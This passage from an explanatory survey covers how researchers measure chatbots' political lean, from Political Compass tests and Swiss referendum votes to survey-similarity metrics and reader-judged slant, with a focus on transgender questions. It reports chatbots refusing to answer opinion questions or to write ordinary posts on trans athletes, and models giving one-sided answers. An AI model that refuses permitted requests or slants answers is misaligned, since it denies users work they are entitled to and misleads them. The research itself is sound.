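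Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports a 2025 repeat of the exercise with seven chatbots. The researchers used Rozado's prompts for the Political Compass and for a 16-question quiz from Pew, asked every question three times and kept the most frequent answer. If a chatbot refused, they told it up to five times to pick an option. Gemini never did, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused far more often than the previous version. The mainstream chatbots that answered were still left of centre, with the partial exception of Grok. It had moved clearly to the right on the Political Compass since Rozado's tests, but Pew's quiz classified it as an "establishment liberal".

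Two of the seven chatbots came from conservative social media companies. Gab's Arya had the most conservative scores, although it gave inconsistent answers to 42.5% of the questions. Truth Social's Truth Search cited conservative outlets but scored on the left in Pew's quiz. A chatbot's brand therefore doesn't reliably predict its score on a quiz, and neither does its score on a different quiz.

Results from Europe are similar, with some local variation. Brussels Signal (2024) reported that ChatGPT strongly preferred left-wing positions and parties when it answered the Wahl-O-Mat questions for Thuringia and Saxony 100 times each. In February and March 2026, researchers at the University of Copenhagen tested models from the ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families on statements from the candidate tests for the 2022 and 2026 Danish elections. All the models were at or left of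 the centre, near the Social Democrats and The Alternative, a green party.

A chatbot that scores on the left doesn't necessarily recommend left-wing parties to voters. The Danish team also created fictitious voters from real candidates' answers and had chatbots recommend a party to each. The chatbots favoured the Red–Green Alliance on the left, the Moderates in the centre and Liberal Alliance on the right. Some never put the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, had Gemini 3 Flash advise 6,022 German survey respondents based on their policy preferences. It named the radical-right AfD about 1.5 times as often as a standard matching formula did, and hardly ever suggested the left-wing parties Die Linke and BSW.

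### Forced choice and wording

By February 2024, 12 studies had given the Political Compass test to language models, and ten of them had used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the test's four answer options. Röttger and colleagues argue that an answer a model gives only when pressed to choose is poor evidence of its politics. They first tested ten models, including versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral, with prompts that listed the four options but didn't tell the model to choose one. The most compliant model, a version of Mistral, picked an option for 76% of the statements, while three of the four GPT versions never picked one.

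The team then read 100 of the answers that did not fit the format. Of these, 63 gave arguments for both sides, 22 gave arguments for one side, and only six were outright refusals. Nearly all 100 included a statement that the model couldn't express an opinion.

Pressure to choose an option affected the models differently. The prompts began with stricter instructions, then added that the user would lose their job without an answer, and finally that the user's grandmother would die. GPT-3.5 chose an option for at least 81% of the statements under every version. Llama 2 complied with the instructions alone but stopped when the threats were added, and GPT-4 almost never chose. An auditor who reports GPT-4's position on the Political Compass has therefore found some way to make it choose.

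The results also depended on small differences in wording. For the two models that complied most, the team wrote ten versions of the opening question, all with the same meaning. GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on the economic scale and −1.9 on the social scale when asked how it "perceives" each statement, but −3.2 and −4.4 when told to "state" its opinion. Each model's largest shift exceeded the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the Political Compass website's chart for 2020. On 23 of the 62 statements, including one that sex outside marriage is usually immoral, GPT-3.5 agreed under one wording and disagreed under another. The wording changed how far the models leaned, but both stayed on the left and libertarian side under all ten versions.

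In the last experiment, the models were told to take a clear stance in free text, such as a blog post or podcast contribution. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 statements, and Mistral on 23. Neither switched the other way on any statement. On the economic scale, about two-thirds of the changes were towards the right. On the social scale, 85% of GPT-3.5's changes and 69% of Mistral's were towards the libertarian side.

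Every switch was towards disagreement, so its political direction depended on how the test's author had phrased the statement. Disagreeing with "the freer the market, the freer the people" counts as left-wing, while disagreeing that the death penalty should be an option counts as libertarian. For these two models, answering in free text moved the social answers further from the authoritarian end, so the experiment does not show that free text makes models more conservative on social questions.

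These models are old, but newer ones have the same problem. In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 yes-or-no questions and then reversed them, so that "yes" became the less liberal answer. The reversal produced unexpected shifts in most of the models they tested. They mainly studied how far models adapt to political examples in the prompt, so the result is better evidence about that adaptation than about default answers. Still, it suggests that an auditor who phrases every question in one direction may partly measure a reaction to the phrasing.

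Defenders of the tests reply that wording matters little for comparisons between models. Barmettler cites an audit by Sakhawat and colleagues in which the choice of model explained over 90% of the variation in scores and phrasing explained under 2%. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) concedes that the fixed format misses much of what a model would say in free text, but defends the Political Compass as a consistent basis for large comparisons. It also cites Rozado's finding that models lean the same way on most tests. When Rozado repeated his experiments without the closing instruction to choose an answer, the chat models' scores changed little, although more of their answers were unusable.

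The reply works for judging which of two chatbots is further left, but not for judging whether chatbots are more progressive than the public. If a new wording moved every model three points to the left, the order of the models would stay the same, but their distance from any country's population would change. The Political Compass provides no public survey data for measuring that distance.

### Swiss referendums

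Switzerland allows an unusual check on these questionnaires, because its citizens vote directly on national policies several times a year. Barmettler first gave Smartvote to 66 models and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament from the six main parties. The questions were in German and came with arguments on both sides, and the models had to choose one of four answers. In general, the models agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party. However, many agreed most with the Green Liberals, who are nearer the centre.

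For each of eight leading models, Barmettler also calculated the rank correlation between a party's left-to-right position and the model's agreement with it. The average was −0.77, where −1 would mean that agreement fell with every step to the right.

The same eight models then voted on 48 national referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026. In the main version, each prompt contained the summary from the government's official booklet, and the model could answer only "yes" or "no". Barmettler compared the answers with the parties' voting recommendations. A ninth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was excluded because it refused to answer 98% of the time.

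On the referendums, the average correlation was +0.34, and five of the eight models agreed most with the centrist Die Mitte. Compared with Smartvote, agreement with the Social Democrats fell by 37 points and with the Greens by 33, but with the centre-right FDP by only 6. Part of the fall occurred because the referendums had two answer options and Smartvote had four. Barmettler argues that this difference can't reverse the order of the parties. The change in the correlations was statistically significant, but none of the eight referendum correlations was significant on its own, so the evidence for a move away from the left is stronger than the evidence for any particular new position.

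Barmettler favors the explanation that models endorse progressive principles in the abstract but become cautious when given a specific bill with costs. Grok and Mistral fit this well. Grok voted no on 45 of the 48 proposals and Mistral on 40, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. The other six models voted yes about half the time, so a general aversion to change explains their results less well.

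Another possible explanation is that the models remembered the results. GPT-5.4 matched the popular result in 47 of the 48 votes, many of which its training text probably covered. Barmettler argues that remembering results would not determine which party a model agrees with. But centre parties are usually on the winning side in Swiss referendums, so a model that repeated the results would agree with them most. The models did not do worse by a statistically significant margin on votes held after their release, but Llama 4 Maverick, for example, had only eight such votes.

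No national referendum in this period concerned transgender people. The closest was the September 2021 vote on same-sex marriage, which 64% of voters approved. Barmettler excluded only two votes from the period, both for their unusual format, so this one should be among the 48, although the paper does not list the models' answers to it. GPT-5.4 matched the popular result in every vote with a winning share above 60%, so it must have voted yes. Grok voted yes only three times, and the totals don't show whether this was one of them. Even a full list of answers would be only indirect evidence of the models' positions on gender identity.

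Some models' answers depended heavily on the language of the question. Barmettler put the referendums to the models in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 98% of the votes and Claude Opus 4.6 on 94%, but Llama 4 Maverick did so on 58% and Mistral on 50%. Mistral voted yes on 17% of the proposals in German and on 82% of those it answered in Romansh, though it refused 42% of the Romansh questions. Barmettler gave the models Smartvote only in German, so their agreement with left-wing parties might be different in French or Italian, at least for the less consistent models.

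## Comparisons with the spread of answers in opinion surveys

Political-orientation tests and voting-advice questionnaires show where a chatbot stands among parties or on a scale, but not how far its answers are from the public's. Opinion surveys allow that comparison because thousands of people have answered the same questions. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared the probability that a model gives each answer option with the share of Americans who chose it. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to other countries. The American question set includes at least one item on transgender people, but the published international results are about other subjects.

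### From a survey question to a set of probabilities

Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in 15 Pew surveys conducted between 2017 and 2021. Each prompt contains a question and its lettered options, and stops where the answer should begin. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, so the researchers could read off the probabilities of "A", "B" and the other letters. They set aside the letter for "refused" and scaled the other probabilities to add up to 100%.

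Suppose a model gives 40% to A, 8% to B and 2% to C, with the other 50% going to the refusal option and to text that isn't a letter. Dividing the three figures by their 50% total turns them into 80%, 16% and 4%. This scaling can hide how much probability went to refusals and other text. The answer letters received at least 30% of the probability on average, so for some models most of it may have gone elsewhere.

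Durmus and colleagues pushed harder for an answer by beginning the model's reply in the prompt. The opening ended with "my answer would be (", so the natural continuation was a letter. This is a forced-choice format, even though the model never has to write a sentence.

The resulting percentages describe how often a model would pick each option if it chose at random according to its probabilities. A model with 98% on one option would give almost every user the same answer, while a model with 60% on one and 40% on another would give different users different answers. The human percentages describe the share of people who hold each view, so comparing the two treats a model as if it were a population.

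### Two measures and a worked example

OpinionQA uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the least amount of "moving" needed to turn one set of percentages into the other. The options stand in order at positions 1, 2, 3 and so on, and moving a share of the answers costs that share multiplied by the number of steps. The similarity score for one question is

Similarity = 1 − W / (N − 1)

where W is the Wasserstein distance and N is the number of options, leaving out refusal. A score of 1 means identical percentages, and 0 means that everyone is at one end of the scale and the model at the other. The score for a whole survey is the average over its questions.

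GlobalOpinionQA, the international collection by Durmus and colleagues, uses the Jensen-Shannon distance instead. If P is the public's set of shares, Q the model's, and M the average of the two, then

JS distance = √( ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M) )

where each sum runs over the options. The similarity score is one minus this distance. With logarithms to base 2, it also runs from 0 to 1. The order of the options plays no part in it, so a model that picks "strongly agree" is as far from a public that all picked "agree" as it is from one that all picked "strongly disagree". Santurkar and colleagues chose the Wasserstein distance to avoid this.

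Pew's question on trans athletes illustrates how the measures work. In February 2025, 66% of Americans favoured requiring trans athletes to compete on teams that match their sex at birth, 19% chose neither side and 15% were opposed. A hypothetical model might put 1% on "favour", 1% on "neither" and 98% on "oppose". For ordered options, the Wasserstein distance can be found by adding up each set of shares from one end and summing the differences between the running totals. After "favour", the totals are 66% for the public and 1% for the model, a difference of 0.65. After "neither", they are 85% and 2%, a difference of 0.83. The distance is 1.48, and the similarity is 1 − 1.48/2, or 0.26.

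The table gives the same calculation for five invented models. The last column is each model's share for "oppose", the progressive answer, minus the public's 15%.

| Model's weight on favour / neither / oppose, % | OpinionQA similarity | GlobalOpinionQA similarity | Progressive gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 / 98 | 0.26 | 0.22 | +83 |
| 25 / 25 / 50 | 0.62 | 0.62 | +35 |
| 34 / 33 / 33 | 0.75 | 0.72 | +18 |
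| 1 / 98 / 1 | 0.61 | 0.25 | −14 |
| 98 / 1 / 1 | 0.77 | 0.62 | −14 |

Both measures give a model a lower score for being more certain than the public, as well as for leaning in a different direction. The model in the last row nearly always gives the majority's answer, yet it scores only 0.77 on one measure and 0.62 on the other, because a third of Americans did not give that answer. On the Jensen-Shannon measure, it scores no higher than the model that picks the minority's answer half the time, and lower than the model that spreads its weight almost evenly. An auditor who knew only that two models scored 0.62 could not tell which was more progressive than the public.

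How a measure treats "neither" also matters, because many chatbots avoid taking sides. A model that almost always chooses "neither" scores 0.61 on the Wasserstein measure, which counts that answer as a halfway point, but 0.25 on the Jensen-Shannon measure, which treats it only as an option that few people chose.

An individual person would also score poorly. An American who favours the requirement has, in effect, 100% on one option and an OpinionQA similarity of about 0.76 to the American public. Someone who chose neither side would score about 0.60 and an opponent about 0.25. The average over all Americans is 0.65. We should therefore expect a low score from any respondent with a settled view, whichever view it is. The case for holding a chatbot to a stricter standard than a survey respondent is that it answers millions of people.

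### OpinionQA and the American public

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all released before ChatGPT or around the same time. They compared each model with the American public and with 60 groups defined by traits such as party, age, religion and income. Every group was closer to the general public than any model was. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change.

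Tuning with human feedback made OpenAI's models less similar to the public overall. The most recent model in the study, text-davinci-003, typically assigned more than 99% of the probability to a single answer. When asked about Joe Biden, it assigned over 99% to approval, far above the share of Democrats who approved of him.

In this method, a liberal lean appears as a gap between a model's similarity scores for different political groups. The untuned model davinci scored 0.772 against very conservative Americans and 0.774 against liberals, while the tuned text-davinci-003 scored 0.661 and 0.721. The tuned model was closer to liberals than to conservatives, but further from both than davinci had been. Its certainty lowered its similarity to everyone, and its liberal lean lowered its similarity to conservatives further.

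To separate the two effects, Santurkar and colleagues repeated the comparison with "sharpened" human answers, which shift nearly all of a group's weight to its most common answer. In the example on trans athletes, the sharpened American public would be 100% in favour of the requirement. The invented model with 98% on "favour" would then score about 0.99, and the one with 98% on "oppose" about 0.02. With sharpened answers, text-davinci-003 closely matched the most common views of liberals and moderates on contentious topics. Certainty alone therefore didn't explain the model's lean, though the model captured none of the disagreement among liberals.

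The models' lean also varied by subject. On religion, text-davinci-003 and its predecessor were closest to conservatives, so a model's overall position may not carry over to gender identity.

OpinionQA has 165 questions on gender and sexuality. Most concern the roles of men and women, such as which sex makes better political leaders, and only ten concern sexuality. One of those ten asks directly whether greater social acceptance of transgender people is good or bad for society, with five answers from "very good" to "very bad". If a model went from complete disagreement with the public on this question to complete agreement, its average score for the 165 questions would rise by only 0.006.

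Even a separate result for the item would be weak evidence of views on policy, since a person may welcome social acceptance and still want sports teams based on sex at birth. The human answers were also collected before support for trans athletes fell and support for restrictions on care for minors rose.

Developers had encouraged the tuned models to avoid taking a stance on contentious issues, but OpenAI's later tuned models assigned only about 2% to 4% probability to the refusal option, compared with a refusal rate of 1.5% among Pew's respondents. In the multiple-choice format, the models gave positions that they might not have given in conversation. Santurkar and colleagues leave open whether the lean would also appear in dialogue. They advise against training models to match the public as closely as possible, partly because a perfect match would reproduce the public's prejudices.

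### GlobalOpinionQA and other national publics

Durmus and colleagues collected 2,556 questions, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. They put the questions to one Anthropic model, which the company had tuned with human feedback and a written list of principles. By default, its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

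A model whose answers are close to those of Western publics is not necessarily progressive, though the score is sometimes read that way. The score doesn't show whether a model is to the left or right of a public, and it averages over questions on subjects as varied as the Greek economy, free speech and trust in foreign governments. A model could be close to Americans overall but well to their left on gender, or close to them because its answers on free markets match theirs.

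Some individual questions show the high certainty that lowers a model's score on this measure. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it. The model favored the same option as most Americans, but their answers were far more divided.

The answer options complicate the comparison on sexual morality. The survey asked people whether they considered sex outside marriage morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. The model gave 0.8% to "morally unacceptable", which about 31% of both Americans and Russians chose. It gave 67.3% to "depends on the situation", which was in the model's list of options although the question does not mention it. Interviewers probably recorded that answer only when people volunteered it. If so, part of the difference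 arises because the model was given an option that respondents were not.

Durmus and colleagues then added a country to the prompt, asking "How would someone from Russia answer" the question. The share on "morally unacceptable" jumped to 73.9%, while "morally acceptable" received 0.5%, although it was the most common answer among Russians, at 42.1%. The model's written explanation referred to Orthodox Christianity and traditional family values. Its answer on whether women should have the same rights as men also changed, from "very important" by default to "not too important" for Russians.

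These examples are the closest the paper comes to gender identity. It reports no result for a question on transgender people, and the World Values Survey's core questionnaire had no such question.

### Country, language and year in the World Values Survey

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, used newer models and more countries. They chose 144 opinion questions from the survey's latest round, which covers 66 countries and territories, and tested eight models, including GPT-5, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1. They showed each model five examples of the format, then had it write a percentage for every answer option rather than reading its internal probabilities. Earlier research had found that written percentages matched human answers better than internal probabilities did, and many companies don't release those probabilities.

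The change of method affects what the scores mean. A model that writes "31%, 4%, 30%, 35%" is describing a spread of opinion rather than picking an answer for itself, and if the prompt names no country, it is unclear whose opinion it is describing. Such a model can score well by describing disagreement realistically, even if it is never undecided itself. This may partly explain why the scores are higher than in OpinionQA. GPT-5 had the highest average across countries, at 0.86.

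DeepSeek-R1's answers had the highest similarity scores with those from the United States and Chile, at about 0.90 and 0.89, and the lowest with those from Egypt and Myanmar, at about 0.79. They were not especially close to answers from China, although a Chinese company developed the model.

Liu and colleagues also calculated how close each country's answers were to the average of all human answers. This comparison is more informative than the raw scores because any plausible set of percentages will be fairly close to a country with middling opinions. The human average matched most countries better than DeepSeek-R1 did, including Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia, despite their high scores. The model did as well as the average or better only for the United States and some other developed countries.

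Prompting the models in another language brought their answers closer to those of people who speak it. Averaged over the eight models, similarity to Chinese respondents rose from 0.812 with English prompts to 0.837 with Chinese ones, and similarity to Germans rose from 0.841 to 0.861 with German prompts. Across ten countries and three kinds of prompt, changing the language increased similarity in more than 82% of cases.

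Durmus and colleagues had reported that translating questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make their model's answers most similar to those of people in the matching country. Both findings can be true, because a model's answers can move towards Chinese opinion when the question is in Chinese and still be closer to American opinion. The studies also used different models, translations and methods of obtaining the percentages. Liu and colleagues took their translations from the survey's own questionnaires where they could.

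For 75 questions that appeared in the last three waves, the models' answers were closest to the most recent survey answers. None of the results measures gender identity separately, and a breakdown by subject could at best offer proxies for it.

### A model's own answer and its estimate of public opinion

A chatbot can describe a country's opinion accurately and still give a different answer itself. It might report that most British people oppose letting trans athletes compete by gender identity, then pick the opposite answer when told to choose. It might also estimate British opinion wrongly but happen to give the majority's answer. An audit of bias needs to measure the chatbot's own answer. Its estimate of public opinion matters for other purposes, such as when a user asks what people in Britain think or a researcher uses a model as a cheap substitute for a survey.

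When Liu and colleagues told GPT-5 to pretend to be from China, the similarity between its answers and those of Chinese respondents rose from 0.83 to 0.90. The model could evidently describe Chinese opinion better than it did by default.

Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, studied only models' estimates of public opinion. They tested four recent models (Gemini 3.6 Flash, GPT-5.5, Qwen3.6-Plus and Claude Opus 4.8) on 40 countries, with survey data from about 1999 to 2023. They instructed each model to estimate the distribution of answers across a population. In a typical prompt, they then began with "Consider adults living in Argentina in 2017" and asked for the probability of each answer to a survey question. They repeated each prompt ten times and averaged the results.

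One of the ten questions was whether homosexuality can be justified, on a scale from 1 ("never justifiable") to 10 ("always justifiable"). This is a proxy for attitudes to gender identity, as there was no question about transgender people. The answers to the ten questions placed each country on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression. The homosexuality question is one of five components of the self-expression scale, along with trust, happiness, signing petitions and political priorities.

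When the prompt named only the country, the models' estimates were on average 0.15 to 0.24 units from that country's latest survey position. For comparison, the average country is 0.40 units from the centre of the map. When the prompt said only "a population of adults", the distance was 0.49 to 0.62 units. These estimates most resembled the ones the same models gave for places such as Uruguay, Argentina, Taiwan and the United States. If other models behave similarly, they may describe a fairly liberal public when the prompt doesn't specify one.

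The 2026 models did much better than the Russian examples from 2023 would suggest, although the tasks differed. Durmus and colleagues recorded how a model would answer for one imagined Russian, while Daryani and colleagues asked models for the whole spread of answers. Three of the four newer models still placed countries too far towards self-expression, by 0.04 units for Claude, 0.09 for GPT and 0.12 for Qwen. Gemini had no such error on average.

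On homosexuality, the models' estimates averaged 4.32, compared with 3.58 in the survey data. The direction fits the general lean, and the estimates for the justifiability of abortion were also too high, at 4.14 compared with 3.23. But these are overall averages, not comparisons for each country in the same year, and the two sets of data may weight countries and years differently. The difference on homosexuality is less than a quarter of the standard deviation among respondents, so it suggests at most a modest overestimate of acceptance.

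Missing data also limit the usefulness of the question on homosexuality. In Egypt, Iraq, Morocco, Peru and Türkiye, it lacked enough answers in at least one wave, so Daryani and colleagues dropped it from those countries' scores. They note that such gaps are most common on sensitive questions in authoritarian, religious and post-conflict societies. Usable figures are often missing for the publics that would best test whether chatbots are more liberal than most of the world.

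The estimates also tended to be out of date. On average, the survey wave closest to a model's estimate was between 4.5 years (Gemini) and 7.0 years (Claude) older than the country's latest wave. The lag varied widely between countries, and for Gemini and Qwen the latest wave was the closest match in more than half of them. Stating the year in the prompt barely helped. The models also understated change where opinion had moved steadily in one direction, and they seldom reproduced a reversal.

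Opinion on trans athletes has recently become more restrictive, so a model with a five-year-old picture of a country such as Spain would considerably overestimate support. It is not known whether current models make this error, because Daryani and colleagues measured the lag only on broad values such as religion and trust.

### Transgender questions and their proxies

The four studies measured different things, and only one used a question that is known to concern transgender people.

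| Study | What the model provided | Publics | Closest item reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santurkar and colleagues | Its own choice | US, with 60 groups | Social acceptance of transgender people (direct item, no separate score) |
| Durmus and colleagues | Its own choice, or that of someone from a named country | Many countries | Sex outside marriage; women's rights (proxies) |
| Liu and colleagues | Percentages for an unnamed or named public | 66 countries and territories | No separate result on gender or sexuality |
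| Daryani and colleagues | An estimate of a country's answers | 40 countries | Whether homosexuality can be justified (proxy) |

None of the four compares models with many national publics on a transgender question. Their results on Western publics can't substitute for such a comparison, since Western countries differ greatly on this subject. The Spanish and British publics, for example, lean opposite ways on official documents and differ widely on single-sex facilities such as toilets, so if a model were close to both on the World Values Survey, its position on either issue would still be unknown.

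The Ipsos figures for Sweden and Japan show how a proxy question could mislead an auditor. Suppose a chatbot supports both same-sex marriage and access to gender-affirming care for teenagers. An auditor using only the marriage question would conclude that the chatbot fits Swedish opinion and is too progressive for Japan. But on teenagers' care, the chatbot would agree with a larger share of Japanese than of Swedes, so the auditor would miss its gap with Swedish opinion and report a gap with Japanese opinion that doesn't exist.

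Ipsos has already published answers on trans athletes from 26 countries, and an auditor could put the same question to current models. If everyone who took neither side or gave no answer is counted as choosing the middle option, a hypothetical model with 98% of its weight on letting trans athletes compete by gender identity would have an OpinionQA similarity of about 0.60 for Thailand, 0.42 for Germany and 0.28 for Great Britain. Even the score for Thailand is low, because 56% of Thais did not choose that answer. A model with 98% of its weight on the opposite answer would score 0.75 for Great Britain. Reporting the shares on each option next to the score would show which of these differences come from the answer the model favors and which from its certainty.

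## Free-text answers judged by reporters and the public

Someone who asks a chatbot about trans athletes sees a few paragraphs of text, not the probabilities that the model gives to lettered survey options. The text may argue for one side, set out both or hint at a preference. Three American audits examined such answers, and each included a question about transgender people. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked members of the public whether the answers seemed slanted. The Washington Post recorded which side's arguments each answer contained. Stray and colleagues asked people on both sides of an issue whether they approved of the answers.

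### Slant as readers perceive it

In 2025 Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford University put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 10,007 Americans then compared the answers in pairs, without seeing the models' names, and made 180,126 evaluations, an average of 18 each. Grimmer explains in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* that the raters said which answer was more biased, or that both or neither were, and gave the direction of the bias. The researchers turned these judgements into a slant score for each model, where zero means no slant and a negative number means a lean towards the Democrats.

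Harrison reports that raters saw a left-leaning slant in nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times as strong as Google's, followed by the models of xAI, the company behind Grok. Models from Google and DeepSeek were on average statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Hall's *AI’s Political Architecture* reports that when the researchers repeated the test in late summer 2025, Grok was the most left-leaning model and Gemini was the only major one without a noticeable lean.

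Republicans saw more slant than Democrats, but Democrats also saw a left-leaning slant in models from seven of the eight companies. Stray and colleagues cite a well-established finding that people with strong views tend to perceive even-handed news coverage as biased against their own side. This tendency could explain some of the slant Republicans saw. But it would make Democrats see a slant to the right, so their agreement that most models lean left is harder to dismiss.

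The 30 topics included transgender rights, a label that could refer to documents, sport or medical care, on which American opinion differs widely. The published averages combine all the topics, but the counts for two models suggest how raters saw their answers on this one. OpenAI's o3 had an average score of −0.17. Raters saw a Democratic slant in its answers on 27 topics and no slant on the other three, so its answer on transgender rights seemed either neutral or, more probably, left-leaning to them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged −0.02. Raters saw a Democratic slant on six topics, a Republican slant on three and none on 21, so its answer on transgender rights most likely seemed neutral.

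OpenAI told Fox Business that its rules for ChatGPT require an objective point of view on political questions and that users can customise the chatbot. The researchers replied that they had measured how the default answers look to users, whatever the company intended.

### The Washington Post's 30-word answers

In June 2026 the Washington Post published a test of six newer models on many of the same topics, including the death penalty, tariffs and trans rights. The Post told the models to write no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade level, and classed each answer as presenting only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones or both.

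GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. The share was 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50% for Gab's Arya, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model answered 30 questions, so one answer changes its share by more than three points.

Google's models came out close to neutral, and OpenAI's strongly left-leaning, in both this test and the 2025 one. DeepSeek's results differed between the tests; American raters had judged its models neutral on average a year earlier. The newer model may have moved to the left, or readers may judge answers more leniently than under the Post's scheme, in which a mild answer that mentions one side's arguments counts the same as a fierce one.

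On trans rights, Grok gave only right-leaning arguments, although across all the questions it gave left-only answers more often than right-only ones. The Decoder notes that this position matches the public stance of Elon Musk, who owns xAI, and suggests that someone at the company deliberately changed the model's output on certain topics. That is possible, since fairly little extra training can shift a model's politics, but one 30-word answer is weak evidence of this. Grok also gave more right-leaning answers than any other model in the test, so it probably gave them on other topics too.

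The totals also show that Claude and Gemini gave no right-only answers, so on trans rights each must have presented either the left-leaning arguments alone or both sides. Gemini presented both sides on 28 of the 30 questions, so it is much more likely to have presented both on trans rights. Claude presented both sides on 17 questions and only the left-leaning arguments on 13, so the odds for its answer are closer to even.

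### The same questions without the word limit

A 30-word answer has little room for arguments from more than one side. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias* reports a replication with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 that removed the Post's instructions in stages. The table gives the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments.

| Condition | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
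| The Post's published result | 80% | 43% |
| Replication with the Post's instructions | Similar | 38% |
| Without the 30-word limit | 62% | 17% |
| Without any of the instructions | 34% | 9% |
| Without instructions or "fringe" questions | 16% | 0% |

Besides the word limit, an instruction not to give "the essay" a title may have affected the answers by leading the models to argue for one side, as essays often do. The difference in that comparison was within the margin of error, however.

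For the last row, the replication kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This leaves out questions on which few people take one of the sides, such as the Post's question about whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territories for resources. The Post counted "yes" as the right-leaning position, although most Republicans would probably answer "no".

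This filter makes sense for questions like the one on conquest, but it could also remove questions about trans people. In Pew's February 2025 survey, 15% of Americans opposed requiring trans athletes to compete by sex at birth. Even if nearly all of them were Democrats, not much more than 30% of Democrats can have been opposed, so the filter might remove a question worded like Pew's. It could remove a question on protection from discrimination for the opposite reason, because 16% of Americans opposed such protection. The filter tends to remove questions on which most of the public agrees, and a chatbot that took the minority side on one of those would be especially far from public opinion.

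An answer can mention both sides and still favour one, so in the replication two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, scored the answers again by stricter criteria. By these criteria, 73% of GPT-5.5's answers and 30% of Claude's showed at least some preference for the left. On a separate measure of overall leaning, 67% of GPT-5.5's answers were left of centre, most of them only moderately, and 81% of Claude's were even-handed. The stricter scores suggest that Claude still had a weaker lean under realistic conditions, where the first table seems to show none, and that GPT-5.5's lean was quite common.

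The same two companies made both the models that assigned these scores and the models being scored. GPT-5.6 Sol's labels matched the Post's on 178 of 180 answers. This is good evidence that the model can detect whether an answer contains one side's arguments or both, but much weaker evidence that it can detect subtle preferences, which the Post's labels didn't measure.

The replication also suggests a possible cause for the lean, one that would apply particularly to questions about trans people. Companies train their models hard to avoid bigotry, and in internet text, hateful posts about LGBTQ people and other minorities often appear alongside ordinary conservative opinions. A model that learns to avoid the hateful posts may also avoid the ordinary opinions. The replication didn't test this explanation, but it is compatible with the refusals of 2024, when chatbots would not write posts against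 trans women's participation in women's tournaments.

### Maximum equal approval

Stray and colleagues define an answer as neutral if it gets as much approval as possible from both sides of an issue while keeping the two levels equal, a standard they call maximum equal approval. They base the definition on approval because counting each side's arguments doesn't show whether the people on that side find the answer acceptable.

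To measure it, they ask people to name their side of an issue, show them an answer and record how far they agree with the statement "I approve of this AI response". Scores run from 0 for "strongly disagree" to 1 for "strongly agree", in steps of 0.25. The averages for the two sides are s₁ and s₂. The table shows invented scores for four answers to a question about trans athletes.

| Invented answer | Approval from people who favour teams based on sex at birth | Approval from people who oppose them |
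|---|---|---|
| Argues for teams based on sex at birth | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Argues for letting trans athletes compete by gender identity | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Refuses to discuss the question | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Gives both sides' arguments | 0.66 | 0.64 |

The first step removes every answer that another one beats with one side without doing worse with the other. The refusal drops out here, since both groups prefer the answer with both sides' arguments. The remaining answers form what economists call the Pareto frontier, where no alternative would please one side more without pleasing the other less. The second step picks from them:

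Maximum equal approval = the answer on the frontier with the smallest |s₁ − s₂|

The differences are 0.35, 0.40 and 0.02, so the answer that gives both sides' arguments wins. If equality were the only criterion, the refusal would have won, because both sides rate it equally low.

In theory, any sensible measure of balance would lead to the same choice as subtracting one score from the other. With enough possible answers, the frontier runs without gaps from answers one side prefers to answers the other prefers. It always slopes downwards, so it crosses the line of equal approval exactly once, and the point where it crosses is the most balanced by any such measure. A real test covers only a few answers and may not include one at the crossing, so Stray and colleagues repeated their analysis with the ratio of the two scores and with the lower of the two. The results barely changed.

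Their test covered 20 American issues. For each issue, they took ten questions from Reddit, two neutral and eight leaning mildly or strongly to one side. Five models answered every question in about 150 words without political instructions. GPT-5.4 also wrote a one-sided answer for each side and an answer that combined the two in paragraphs of equal length. Each of 7,434 Americans read four answers, all on different issues, without knowing which model had written them.

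The table shows the average approval over all 20 issues, from the more conservative and the more liberal side of each.

| Answers | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
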